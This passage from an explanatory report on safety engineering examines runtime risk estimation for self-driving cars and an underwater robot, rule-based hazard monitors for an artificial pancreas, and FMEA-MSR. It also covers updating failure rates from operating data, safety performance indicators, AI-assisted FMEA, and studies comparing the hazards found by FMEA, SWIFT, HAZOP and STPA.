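Across all the runs, however, high estimates are usually too high. On the trend line through all the results, an estimate of 2 collisions a minute corresponds to about 1.3 observed. Low estimates tend to be too low. A separate line for estimates up to 1 shows about 0.5 observed collisions a minute for an estimate of 0.4. *ReSonAte* discusses only the overestimates, but the underestimates are more dangerous, because a car keeps driving when its estimated risk is low.

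The engineers also compared the running estimate with a fixed rate of 0.829 collisions a minute, the average they observed afterwards. No fixed estimate made in advance could have done better than this rate, but the running estimate fitted the results better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 compared with −740.7. Chance is very unlikely to explain the difference of 30.9, but over 608 results it means the running estimate made each result only about 5% more probable on average. The engineers also seem to have used a few of the 46 scenes to estimate the barriers, which would make the test slightly easier.

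The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs take far longer. They lengthened each cycle of the driving software from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds, and a car at 50 km/h travels 2.7 metres in the added time.

A second example, an underwater robot that follows a pipeline, suggests that the method can work for other machines. When one of the robot's thrusters lost power, the estimated likelihood of a collision rose to 0.25, then fell to 0.15 after the robot redistributed the work among its thrusters. The engineers hadn't yet compared these estimates with actual collisions.

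### Shared failures and rare failures

When the software multiplies the barriers' chances of failing, it assumes that they fail independently in any given state. Rain can weaken both the cameras and the radar without making the estimate wrong, as long as the state includes rain and the software uses the barriers' failure probabilities in rain. The estimate can be wrong when the state leaves out a shared cause. Suppose slush covers the cameras and the radar 5% of the time and no monitor detects it. Both barriers then fail for one obstruction in twenty, which alone produces 2 × 0.05 = 0.1 collisions a minute. The formula still gives 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is too low even though the barriers' average success rates of 90% and 80% are correct.

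The test car has a shared weakness of this kind. The driving network and the emergency brake send their commands through the same component, which calculates how much to steer, accelerate or brake. If that component fails, it can disable both barriers.

Rare failures are even harder to estimate. The simulated car collided every 72 seconds on average, so a few hundred runs produced plenty of failures to count, but a car fit for public roads would produce almost none. If a barrier never fails in 300 runs, Laplace's rule puts its chance of failure at 1 in 302. With two such barriers and two obstructions a minute, the estimate would be one collision every 760 hours, however safe the car really was. Engineers would need about a million simulations to show that a barrier fails only once in a million times. Concentrating on difficult situations could reduce this number, but the Vanderbilt engineers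 leave that to future work.

### From a fault tree to a Bayesian network

The bow-tie diagrams in ReSonAte can represent one cause that acts at several points on a path only through the state. A Bayesian network can represent such a cause directly, because one variable may influence any number of others. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* uses a Bayesian network for a self-parking car.

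The analysis begins with a hazard, a collision with a pedestrian hidden by other objects. Engineers trace the events that lead to the hazard and those that follow from it, and draw a fault tree. They then attach measurable conditions to the basic events. For obstacle detection, these include rain, fog, light, the angle of the sun and the car's speed. Each condition has numerical limits. Heavy rain, for example, means at least 7.7 millimetres an hour.

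To turn the fault tree into a Bayesian network, the engineers make each event a variable and each causal link an arrow. They replace the AND and OR gates with tables of conditional probabilities. Experts provide the initial probabilities, and data from simulation or operation can refine them. Unlike a gate, a table can represent a cause that only sometimes produces its effect, such as a 30% chance that the detector misses a pedestrian in heavy rain. The network can also represent the same rain lengthening the braking distance.

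The engineers add variables for how well the training data covered the relevant situations, how thoroughly they tested the detector, and how much its output varies when they switch off random parts of it.

The running confidence value that the software calculates is harder to check than a collision rate. Anyone can compare an estimate of 0.4 collisions a minute with a count of collisions, but it isn't clear what observation would prove a confidence of 80% wrong. The study demonstrates the calculation in CARLA without testing its accuracy.

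Engineers need to check anything the software learns by itself. One study used simulated runs to refine the limits within which a car may operate. In its example, one rule puts a car travelling at 60 km/h outside those limits, but another puts the same car inside them if there is little rain.

### Monitors with rules from STPA

Engineers can also use a hazard analysis to write rules rather than estimate a rate. STPA suits this well because an unsafe control action already specifies an action and the situation in which it is dangerous.

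In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) used this approach to decide what to monitor in an emergency brake and where. When their brake controller slows the car, it also sends a status signal so that the speed controller stops accelerating. If that signal is wrong, the speed controller could accelerate against the brakes. The signal might be wrong because a sensor supplied bad data, the controller made a mistake, or the message arrived late. To detect these causes, they use three types of monitor, which check data, the controller's behaviour and communication. A monitor close to the source can raise the alarm before the unsafe action happens, which leaves more time to respond.

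*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) measured how well such rules work. In an artificial pancreas, software reads a glucose sensor and controls an insulin pump for a person with type 1 diabetes. Too much insulin can cause seizures or death, and too little can damage tissue.

Zhou and colleagues used the accident model behind STPA to describe each situation by the glucose level, the amount of insulin still active in the body, and whether each is rising or falling. They combined these with the controller's four possible commands (increase, decrease, stop or maintain insulin) to write 12 rules. Under one rule, the controller must not decrease insulin when glucose is above its target and rising while active insulin is below a threshold and falling.

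The hazard analysis determines the form of this rule but not the threshold. To learn the thresholds for each patient, the researchers introduced faults into the controller, such as freezing a value or setting it to its maximum. They ran 8,820 simulations, each covering about 12 hours, on each of two simulators. They compared the monitors by F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards the monitor catches and has a maximum of 1.

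| Monitor | F1, first simulator | F1, second simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 12 rules with learned thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 12 rules without learned thresholds | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Best neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Mathematical model of the patient's glucose | 0.73 | 0.96 |
| General medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 |

Without learned thresholds, the rules did slightly worse than the best neural network, so the gain came from combining the hazard analysis with data. Changed conditions also affected the version with learned thresholds less. In simulations without artificial faults, its F1 score fell by 3.9%, while those of the machine-learning monitors fell by at least 48.9%.

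Thresholds learned from other patients worked less well. In three patients with separately reported results, monitors using these thresholds missed 21% to 28% of hazards, compared with at most 2% for thresholds learned from the patient's own data. A new user would therefore need to collect data for a period before the monitor reached full accuracy.

Detecting a hazard was much easier than preventing it. The monitor gave about two hours' warning on average, but its corrections prevented only 54% of the hazards. One reason is that the system has only an insulin pump, so it can withhold further insulin but can't remove what the body has already received. Corrections triggered by false alarms also caused eight new hazards, compared with 227 for a monitor based on a decision tree, which prevented 40% of the original hazards.

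These results depend on favourable conditions. The simulated patients didn't eat or exercise, both of which change glucose levels considerably. The researchers also assumed that the monitor receives correct sensor data, so a faulty glucose sensor could give both the controller and the monitor wrong readings.

### FMEA for monitoring and system response

Carmakers have a way to assess monitors of this kind before release. The supplementary FMEA in the 2019 AIAG and VDA handbook is called FMEA-MSR, for "monitoring and system response". Quality Training Portal's *AIAG-VDA FMEA-MSRs* explains that it keeps the severity rating (S) and replaces occurrence and detection with two others:

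- Frequency (F) rates how often the fault is likely to occur while customers use the car.
- Monitoring (M) rates how well the car or its driver will detect the fault and respond to it.

The team then looks up all three ratings in a separate Action Priority table.

To set the monitoring rating (M), engineers first determine the fault tolerant time interval, the shortest time in which a fault could lead to a hazardous event if no safety mechanism acted. The first printing of the handbook defined this interval as the maximum time, which AIAG corrected to the minimum in 2020. If detection and response together take longer than this interval, M is 10, the worst rating.

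This can change the assessment of a failure that the original FMEA already rated. In the brake's FMEA, an overheated processor that stopped all output had the best possible detection rating, 1, because the car runs a self-test every second. But suppose a pedestrian can step out so close to the car that losing the camera network becomes dangerous after half a second. A test that runs once a second is then too slow, so M is 10. Engineers could run the test ten times a second and let the radar take over immediately.

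If the radar takes over, the car may brake later than usual but still brake. FMEA-MSR records this milder effect alongside the original one. According to release notes from the software company Ansys, the team uses the severity of the milder effect to find the priority when monitoring gets the best rating, M = 1.

The team gives each monitor a fixed rating before release, but ReSonAte's probability for the emergency brake drops from 83% to almost zero as rain increases. A team rating that brake would have to choose one figure for all weather or write separate rows for dry and wet roads.

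*FMEA application to ensure cybersecurity* (Balboena Bregalda, 2023) explains that FMEA-MSR leaves failures of the monitor itself to the ordinary design FMEA. A self-test that always reports "healthy" therefore needs its own row in the design FMEA, or the good monitoring rating may be worthless.

### Hazards missing from the running estimate

If analysts overlook a hazard at the design stage, it is normally missing from the running estimate too. ReSonAte's diagram for the car covers collisions with pedestrians and vehicles ahead, but not a lorry hitting the car from behind. When the estimated risk becomes too high, the car simply stops. If it stops in the fast lane of a motorway, the estimate doesn't include the risk of being hit from behind.

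The 12 rules for the artificial pancreas also have a gap, because none of them forbids increasing insulin when glucose is slightly above target but falling fast and a lot of insulin is still active. The extra insulin could push glucose dangerously low later, and by the time another rule applies, the pump can't remove it. The high scores suggest this rarely mattered in the simulations, but Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the monitor depends heavily on complete and accurate rules.

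Monitors for unfamiliar inputs, such as SafeML, offer partial protection. ReSonAte's monitor can lower the driving network's probability of success when an image looks unusual, even if nobody listed the reason in advance. But it can only change the probability of a barrier already in the diagram, and can't add a path to a different accident.

Other hazards are absent or impossible to analyse at the initial design. Rismani and colleagues call these "emergent hazards". They can arise when software keeps learning in operation, when developers retrain a model, or when people start using it differently. If the driving network in ReSonAte's car received even an ordinary update, the collision estimates would still reflect the old network's strengths and weaknesses until someone reran the 300 simulations.

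## How do operating data change the design-stage analysis?

After a packaging line has run for a year, the plant has records of what its FMEA team could only guess during design, such as how often people enter the robotic arm's zone and how often the camera misses them. Different records change different parts of the FMEA.

| What the records contain | What changes in the FMEA | Example from the packaging line |
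|---|---|---|
| How often a known failure happens | Occurrence rating | The camera misses 6 people in 2,000 entries |
| Alarms that come late or not at all | Detection rating | A sensor on the gate reacts only after the arm has moved |
| Incidents and near misses that fit no row | A new failure mode | The arm catches a broom that a worker pushes in from outside the zone |
| Conditions the team didn't assume | Scope | Cleaners start working at night in reflective jackets |

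When the camera misses a worker, the miss counts towards the occurrence rating, because the failure mode in this FMEA is the system not detecting a worker. The detection rating depends on whether another control, such as the gate sensor, catches the camera's mistake. A team using FMEA-MSR would change the monitoring rating (M) instead of the detection rating.

The broom is the most valuable of these findings, because the plant could count camera misses for years without discovering it. Hospitals have also found risks in their incident records that their FMEA teams hadn't listed.

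### Updating an occurrence estimate

Suppose the team estimated before launch that the camera would miss 1 person per 1,000 entries. In the first year, the plant records 6 misses in 2,000 entries, or 3 per 1,000. Simply adopting the new figure would throw away whatever the team learned from its tests. Instead, the team can give the design estimate a weight, expressed as a number of entries, and add the counts together. With a weight of 1,000 entries, the design estimate counts as 1 miss in 1,000, and the new estimate is

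(1 + 6) / (1,000 + 2,000) = 7 / 3,000 ≈ 2.3 per 1,000.

The weight has a large effect on the result.

| Weight of the design estimate | Calculation | New estimate per 1,000 entries |
|---|---|---|
| 100 entries | 6.1 / 2,100 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 entries | 7 / 3,000 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 entries | 16 / 12,000 | 1.3 |

If the plant's scale separates two occurrence ratings at 2 per 1,000, the weight given to the design-stage estimate determines whether the rating goes up. A weight of 1,000 is reasonable if the team watched about 1,000 realistic test entries, but the weight should be much lower if the estimate came from a discussion. The team should write down the weight before anyone sees the operating data, because people can easily find reasons for a high weight once the data look bad.

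Averaging can also hide a mismatch between the test results and the operating data. If the camera's true miss rate were 1 person per 1,000, the chance of six or more misses in 2,000 entries would be less than 2%. Before settling on 2.3, the team should therefore find out whether the tests were too easy or something on the line has changed.

The estimate is also too low if some misses go unnoticed. The camera can't log the people it misses, so the plant learns of a miss only when a worker reports it, another sensor catches it or somebody reviews the video. If people notice only half of the misses, the real number is 12, and the estimate should be 13 in 3,000, or 4.3 per 1,000. With 20,000 entries logged the same way, the estimate would be more precise but still about half the true rate. The plant could instead have someone check the video of a random sample of entries, or test the camera with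 a dummy. Either check may make the camera appear to get worse when the plant is only finding more of its misses.

### Accident rates in changing conditions

A single average hides differences between conditions. Suppose that 4 of the 6 misses happened during the 400 entries at night. The camera missed 10 people per 1,000 entries at night and 1.25 by day. If the plant reschedules maintenance so that half of all entries happen at night, the average miss rate rises from 3 to 5.6 per 1,000, even though the camera hasn't changed.

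Popov (2025), in *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)*, shows how to handle such changes for self-driving cars. He divides driving into conditions, such as motorways in sunshine or city streets in snow, and counts the miles and accidents in each. He uses the miles to estimate each condition's share of the driving, and the miles and accidents together to update the accident rate within each condition, adding counts as on the packaging line. The overall rate is the sum of these rates, each multiplied by that condition's share of the driving. Popov uses probability distributions instead of single figures, so the result also shows how uncertain the rate is.

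The calculation can use a car's own records for where it drives and the whole fleet's records for accident rates, because the fleet has driven far more miles in each condition than any one car.

The accident databases Popov examined in the US, the UK and Germany weren't detailed enough to test this on, so he made up an example in which five cars each drive 100 miles. One of the five conditions is much more dangerous than the others, and he initially assumes that it accounts for 10% of driving. Car 1 drives 7 miles in it and car 3 drives 45. Popov plots whole distributions, but his inputs also give these average accident rates.

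| Accidents per 1,000 miles | If no car has an accident | If car 3 has two accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Initial estimate for every car | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Car 1, own records | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Car 1, fleet's accident rates | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Car 3, own records | 3.0 | 4.0 |
| Car 3, fleet's accident rates | 2.6 | 3.4 |

Car 3's estimated risk, based on its own records, rises from 2.3 to 3.0 after 100 miles without an accident because the car drives so much in the dangerous condition. Car 1 has no accidents in either case, but its estimate takes car 3's accidents into account when it is based on fleet data.

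These results also depend on the chosen weights. Popov gives his assumed mix of conditions a weight of only 100 miles, while the assumed accident rates have weights of about 300 to 1,500 miles. New driving therefore changes the mix much more than the rates. If the mix also had a weight of 1,500 miles, car 3's own records without accidents would leave its estimate at 2.3.

With individual estimates, a manufacturer could warn only the owners whose cars drive in risky conditions. Popov contrasts this with Waymo's recall of all its robotaxis after an accident in Phoenix. A targeted warning makes sense if the risk comes from where a car drives, but a fault in software that every car uses may still require a full recall. Popov's basic calculation doesn't represent such a fault well, because it treats the uncertainties about accident rates in different conditions as independent. He shows that linking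 them makes high overall accident rates more likely.

Combining the records of many cars speeds up learning, but measuring rare accidents still takes a great deal of driving. Popov cites earlier research that found it would take more than tens of millions of miles to show that self-driving cars are about as safe as human drivers. As a rough rule, N miles without an accident show with 95% confidence that the accident rate is below 3 per N miles. A company that wants to claim less than one accident per 10 million miles therefore needs about 30 million accident-free miles. Popov's method produces an estimate from any amount of driving, but if a company reports such a low rate after a few thousand miles, the figure comes almost entirely from the initial assumptions.

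### Tying a safety claim to a measurement

Accidents are too rare to give early warning, so UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires companies to track safety performance indicators. Each indicator combines a measured quantity with a limit and belongs to one claim in the safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough. For the packaging line, the claim might be "the camera misses at most 2 people per 1,000 entries", and the indicator would count the people the gate sensor detects but the camera misses.

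*Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes lagging indicators, such as the number of incidents, from leading ones, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe. UL 4600 doesn't allow a company to rely on lagging indicators alone. When an indicator crosses its limit, the company has to treat the claim as false and respond, for example by lowering the vehicles' speed, restricting where they drive or grounding the fleet. An indicator within its limit doesn't prove the claim, however, because the gate sensor, for example, could miss the same people as the camera.

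A dynamic safety case is one that engineers connect to such measurements and revise as results come in. Denney and Pai introduced the term with a colleague in 2015. They illustrate the idea with invented figures for their self-taxiing aircraft. One of its barriers has to switch off the neural network when the network can no longer estimate the aircraft's position reliably. In 32 tests before release, this barrier fails 8 times, so its estimated probability of success is 75%. The indicator allows at most 2 failures in 10 taxi operations in the same conditions.

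Then, to get more aircraft through, the airport lets the network stay in control for longer, and the barrier fails 4 times in 10 operations, which breaks the limit. Adding these counts to the earlier ones gives 30 successes in 42, or 71%. The chance of running off the runway rises by about half, from 1.6 to 2.4 per 100,000 operations, when the analysis uses this rate and a higher estimate of how often the runway markings are hard to see. The official risk class stays at "low", so a manager who looked only at the class would miss the increase. If the airport also delays emergency braking, the chance rises to 24 per 100,000, fifteen times the original figure.

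Ten operations are too few for a reliable alarm. A barrier that still works exactly 75% of the time would break this limit in 47% of such samples. Denney and Pai also seem to count the six operations without a failure as successes of the barrier, although their calculation for the runway markings assumes a problem in only four of the ten. If the aircraft needed the barrier only those four times, the barrier failed every time, and the combined estimate would be 24 in 36, or 67%. Engineers should divide failures by the number of times a system needed the barrier, which is harder to count than operations.

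Adding counts also has a safety drawback, because many old successes can hide a recent problem. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) proposes an alternative for a neural network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In tests before release, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106. If it missed 10 of the next 20, adding the counts would raise its miss rate only from 4.3% to 4.7%.

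They divide confidence in a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, the values are

- belief: r / (r + s + 2)
- disbelief: s / (r + s + 2)
- uncertainty: 2 / (r + s + 2).

The cone tests give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues raise the uncertainty because such a low value would imply that the test images were beyond question. In operation, the indicator checks each camera image and registers a violation if the network missed more than a set share of nearby cones. Belief in the claim rises gradually as images without violations accumulate, but a violation immediately shifts belief to disbelief.

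An operator using this method would react faster, but the number is no longer an estimate of how often the network misses a cone. An FMEA team could therefore use it as a signal to investigate but shouldn't convert it into an occurrence rating. The indicator also requires a list of the cones actually present. Herd and colleagues have this list because they work in the CARLA simulator, but a car on a real road doesn't have one.

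Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026), in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, describe the same difficulty for pedestrians at a crossing. Safety engineers want to know the probability that the car fails to detect a pedestrian, which nobody can measure directly on the road. Engineers who know the detector may suggest substitutes, such as the network's estimated uncertainty, the weather or the time of day. A substitute needs its own test, because a network can be wrong and still report high confidence, as the pedestrian detector that mistook people for statues would have done.

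### When to reopen the analysis

A team can update a frequency every month without rethinking the FMEA, but some events cast doubt on the analysis itself. Many industries wait for the next scheduled safety review, and these reviews are often a year or more apart. Popov considers such a delay a risk in itself. A plant can instead decide in advance which events will require the FMEA team to meet again.

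After the model is retrained, the old counts describe a network the plant no longer uses. UL 4600 requires companies to record which version each measurement came from, and to consider at each software update whether the indicators need updating too. The plant can keep some of the old evidence at a reduced weight, for example by treating 7 misses in 3,000 entries as 0.7 in 300, so that results from the new network soon outweigh it. It can also test the new network on recordings of every known miss. If developers trained the network on those recordings, though, a perfect score is little evidence that it will detect other people in other poses.

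When the system is used at a new site or by a new user group, the team should compare the actual conditions with those in the FMEA's scope. For a plant with mostly night work, the team should use the night figure of 10 misses per 1,000. A site with much taller shelves may require new FMEA rows. Popov suggests a similar check for fleets, in which the manufacturer reviews safety if the observed mix of driving conditions differs from the one it assumed.

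**An alarm rate outside its normal band.** Suppose the line's monitor usually raises 20 alarms a week. If the alarms are independent, the weekly count will fall outside a band of 11 to 29 by chance about one week in thirty. A higher count may mean that conditions have changed. A lower one can be just as worrying, because the monitor may have stopped working. Since some of these departures will be due to chance, a technician should check the line first and call in the FMEA team only if the cause is unclear or the count stays outside the band.

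If the FMEA has a row for an incident or serious near miss, the team has to find out why the controls failed. If it doesn't, the team should also look for related failures that it overlooked. Ratiu and colleagues propose monitoring the indicators themselves in this way. When an accident happens without warning from any leading indicator, the set of indicators has a gap. If new violations arrive before people have finished analysing earlier ones, the company should restrict operation at once. The researchers hadn't yet tested these checks in practice.

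*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) gives new laws, standards and safety mechanisms as further reasons to revise a safety case, but treats field data as the main source of improvements.

### AI-assisted FMEA

Keeping an FMEA current takes a lot of clerical work. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) reviews attempts to automate it. The review finds that companies often treat FMEA as a one-off compliance document, and that inconsistent wording makes it hard to update or connect to a changing design. Useful evidence in maintenance logs, repair reports and operators' comments goes unread because nobody has time to go through it.

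Software can sort much of this text. In a study by Kulkarni and colleagues that the review describes, people labelled under 10% of a set of maintenance records and a program learned to identify the failure modes in the rest. Its F1 score was 0.89, and labelling time fell from 52 hours to under 10 minutes. The program still makes errors, so a plant that used its results unchecked in occurrence ratings would count some failures in the wrong rows of its FMEA.

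Language models can also draft new entries. Xu used ChatGPT to suggest failure modes for products including electric scooters and car seats. Some of the suggestions were failure modes that human analysts had missed, but ChatGPT's severity, occurrence and detection ratings were inconsistent. Younus and colleagues recommend that experts keep control of the ratings and check the drafts.

The poor ratings aren't surprising, at least for occurrence. A language model's training data may describe many ways cameras fail, but without the records the model has no basis for estimating how often this camera missed somebody last month. It makes sense to use the model to suggest FMEA rows and sort logs, but to calculate frequencies from counts.

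Other software learns to assign ratings from past examples. Sader and colleagues trained models on 1,532 recorded failures and reported precision and recall of about 87% to 93%. Younus and colleagues describe this as replicating expert reasoning, so a high score may mean only that the software makes the same guesses as the experts. The studies in the review mostly concern conventional products and equipment, so they offer little evidence on how well a language model would list the failures of another neural network.

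An expert reviewing a model's draft can easily strike out an implausible row but has to think independently to notice a missing one. A team could therefore write its own list first and then compare it with the draft.

### The people who hold the data

Even with good software, the data may never reach the FMEA. On the packaging line, the maintenance department might keep the log of near misses, the company that built the line might own the FMEA, and a third company might have trained the camera network. The maintenance staff may not know that the FMEA contains an estimate of 1 miss per 1,000 entries, and the engineers who wrote the FMEA may have moved to another project when the line opened.

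In autotech.agil, a German research project with four prototype vehicles, communication between the groups involved remained a central challenge, and it was often unclear who needed which information about the vehicles' performance. Schubert and colleagues developed a process with defined roles to address this. Safety engineers specify what they need to know, experts on each function explain what the vehicle can measure, and system architects provide the connections. A coordinator brings them together and documents the decisions. The process comes from a single project and concerns performance indicators in general, but an FMEA team also needs someone to connect a rating with a source of data.

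It helps to plan data collection during design, because a plant can't analyse measurements it didn't store. For each high-priority FMEA row, the team can name the record that would change the rating, the person who supplies it and the person with authority to act on it. If several companies are involved, their contracts have to allow them to share the data.

Plant managers may be reluctant to collect operating data because they fear blame for near misses, and suppliers may not welcome evidence that could lead to an expensive recall. Legal duties to monitor products after sale can push companies to collect the data, but near-miss counts will still be too low if workers expect to get in trouble for reporting that they walked into a robot's work zone while the arm was moving.

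## Does using several methods find more hazards, and what does it cost?

Two methods usually produce a longer list of hazards than one, but part of the gain may come from spending more hours looking. In *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014) compared two methods in a health service, keeping conditions as equal as they could.

### Two workshops at an anticoagulation clinic

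The service runs clinics in north London for people who take warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Pharmacists test each patient's blood about every six to eight weeks and set the next dose using decision-support software.

Two groups of five took part, each with three pharmacists, an administrator and a software developer. None had used such methods before. The same two facilitators led both workshops on the same day, and both groups worked from the same diagram of the clinic's tasks. One group used SWIFT, the structured what-if technique, in which facilitators go through the tasks and ask questions such as "What if the patient list was not obtained". The other used a version of FMEA adapted to health care and rated each failure for likelihood and severity.

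| | SWIFT | Health-care FMEA |
|---|---|---|
| Length of workshop | 2 hours | 6 hours, including half an hour for lunch |
| Risks found | 61 | 72 |
| Fully matched on the other list | 17 | 16 |
| Partly matched | 11 | 14 |
| Not matched | 33 | 42 |

The match counts differ slightly because one entry on one list can correspond to two on the other. Even counting partial matches, each group found less than half of what the other found.

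The groups agreed least on the most serious risks. The FMEA group gave 12 risks its highest rating and marked them for further analysis. Five of these had only a partial match on the SWIFT list, and seven had no match. The unmatched risks included recording the wrong dose and failing to make sure that a patient understood a new dose. One of the partly matched risks was failing to understand the limits of the decision-support software. The SWIFT group chose three risks as particularly important. The FMEA group had also found two of these but had not rated them as high risks, and it had covered much of the third, a failed or delayed referral, in several narrower entries.

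Both groups also missed problems the service already knew about. Investigations of past incidents had identified communication with other health services, particularly GPs, as a key problem, but it was largely absent from both lists. The task diagram covered only work under the clinic's own control, so neither group had a reason to consider what happens when a patient moves between services. Neither group mentioned the safe handling of needles, or differences between the clinic's electronic record and the paper record that patients carry. Adding a second method doesn't help with gaps like these if both methods start from the same diagram.

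### Estimating how many risks both workshops missed

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, tagging and releasing them, and then catching a second batch. If half of the second batch have tags, the first batch was probably about half of the population. Safety analysts can make the same capture-recapture estimate by treating one list of hazards as the tagged animals and the other as the second catch. Potts and colleagues used a version of the formula by the statistician Chapman:

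N = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of risks on the two lists, m is the number on both, and N is the estimated total. If a partial match counts as half, m is about 23, and

N = (73 × 62) / 24 − 1 ≈ 188.

Potts and colleagues report an estimated total of 190 risks, because the overlap, m, varies slightly with the list it is counted from. The two lists together contain about 72 + 61 − 23 = 110 different risks, or 58% of the estimated total. The FMEA list contains 38% of the total and the SWIFT list 32%.

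The estimate depends on what counts as a match. It rises to about 250 if only full matches count, and falls to about 150 if partial matches count as full ones. Matching also takes judgement. When two researchers first compared the lists independently, their agreement was only moderate, at 0.48 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The formula assumes that the two searches are independent and that all risks are equally easy to find. Suppose a clinic has 300 risks, of which 100 are obvious and 200 obscure, and each method finds half of the obvious ones and 5% of the obscure ones. Each list then has 60 risks, and about 25 appear on both. The formula gives a total of roughly 140, so the clinic would believe it had found two-thirds of its risks when it had found less than a third. If FMEA and SWIFT tend to find the same easy risks, the true total at the London service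 is higher than 190.

The estimate can also be too high, because two methods that direct people to different kinds of risk will overlap little even when few risks remain. Risks that neither method could have found, such as those outside the task diagram, don't affect the estimate. The figure of 190 is therefore good evidence that neither workshop found every risk, but a poor guide to how many are left.

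### How much of the difference comes from the people?

Besides using different methods, the two workshops had different participants, and the SWIFT group had less than half as much time. Potts and colleagues argue that structured methods are supposed to produce similar results whoever uses them, but they also cite an earlier study in which two groups used FMEA on the same process and found few of the same failures. A second FMEA with five new people might have added as many risks as SWIFT did. Because only one group used each method, nobody can separate the effect of the method from the effect of the group.

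*Measuring Hazard Identification* (Caseley, Guerra and Froome, 2006) reports how far two teams agreed when they used much the same methods. The teams were contractors competing for one British Ministry of Defence contract, for equipment fitted to a land-based mobile platform. Both worked from the same requirements and safety standard, and both used HAZOP, checklists and experience from similar projects. Independent safety auditors compared their hazard lists midway through this phase of the project and again at the end.

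| | Midway | End |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards on contractor 1's list | 45 | 40 |
| Hazards on contractor 2's list | 33 | 41 |
| On both lists | 22 | 35 |
| Estimated total | 68 | 47 |

At the end, each contractor had found 85% to 88% of the estimated total, and together they had found 46 of 47. The contractors agreed far more than the two groups at the clinic, but they had worked far longer. They spent 344 and 350 hours on early safety tasks that included the preliminary hazard list.

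Part of the improvement may have come from looser matching, since a different auditor compared the lists the second time. The total of 47 could also be too low, because two teams with similar checklists are likely to overlook the same hazards. Even so, experienced engineers missed simple hazards. One contractor listed excessive vibration and the other listed inadequate ventilation, but neither hazard appeared on both lists.

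### Checking FMEA against incident reports

Two lists can agree closely and still leave out the most common failures. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) therefore compared FMEA results with what had gone wrong in practice. Two teams from different hospitals in the same English NHS trust had each used FMEA to analyse how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin. A researcher who followed pharmacists on the wards for two weeks recorded the same main steps as the teams, so the teams had understood the process.

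Their list of failures was less complete. Over three years, staff at the trust had reported 22 incidents within the scope of the analysis. Thirteen were of a type that the two FMEA teams had listed. The other nine were seven missed doses, the most common type of reported incident, and two prescriptions for the wrong route into the body.

A second method might have helped here, because HAZOP's guide word "none" and STPA's category of missing control actions both cover missed doses. But the hospitals could also have found the problem by reading their own incident reports, which would probably have taken less time than another series of meetings.

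The teams' frequency ratings also differed from the incident reports. The teams expected most of the failures to happen at least once a month, while the staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them to recur about once a year. This is weaker evidence against FMEA than the missed doses, because hospital staff don't report every incident, and the teams may have been right that many failures go unrecorded.

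Outside reviewers can also check an FMEA, but they may be hard to find. Shebl and colleagues asked 56 health-care workers to comment on their FMEA results, and only three had replied after three weeks of reminders. One of them immediately pointed out failures the FMEA had missed, such as not checking for allergies.

### FMEA, fault trees and STPA

The researchers who developed STPA also ran many of the early studies that favoured it. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) compared STPA with FMEA and fault trees in an experiment with 21 students at the University of Stuttgart.

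The students worked in three groups of seven and analysed the software in three systems: a train door control, anti-lock brakes, and an aircraft system that warns pilots of other aircraft nearby. Each group used every method once, each time on a different system, so no group could reuse what it had learned about a system from an earlier analysis. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours for the analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner counted the software safety requirements that each group wrote.

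| Average per task | Fault trees | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 88 minutes | 94 minutes | 116 minutes |
| Share of all requirements | 23% | 33% | 44% |
| Share of requirement types covered | 40% | 63% | 70% |

In the experiment, beginners took 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA but produced 36% more requirements. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* repeats a claim by two of STPA's leading proponents that it takes less time than older methods. The experiment doesn't support that claim for beginners.

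The shares of requirements add up to 100%, so they appear to divide one pooled count among the three methods. They don't show how many requirements each method missed or how many any two methods had in common, so a team can't use them to predict what combining methods would find. The experiment also produced only nine group reports, three for each method, and the students had little experience with safety analysis.

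Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, measured the overlap between the two methods on an automatic emergency brake that warns the driver before braking. One researcher had analysed the brake with STPA for an earlier paper, and another, who hadn't seen the results, used FMEA. Both researchers estimated that they spent about the same amount of time.

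STPA found 22 hazards and FMEA found 21. The researchers report that both methods found 13 of these, only STPA found 9, and only FMEA found 8. In their table, however, 13 FMEA entries match only 11 STPA entries, which would leave 11 hazards that only STPA found. Either way, there are 30 different hazards, so using both methods found about 40% more than using one, and took about twice as long.

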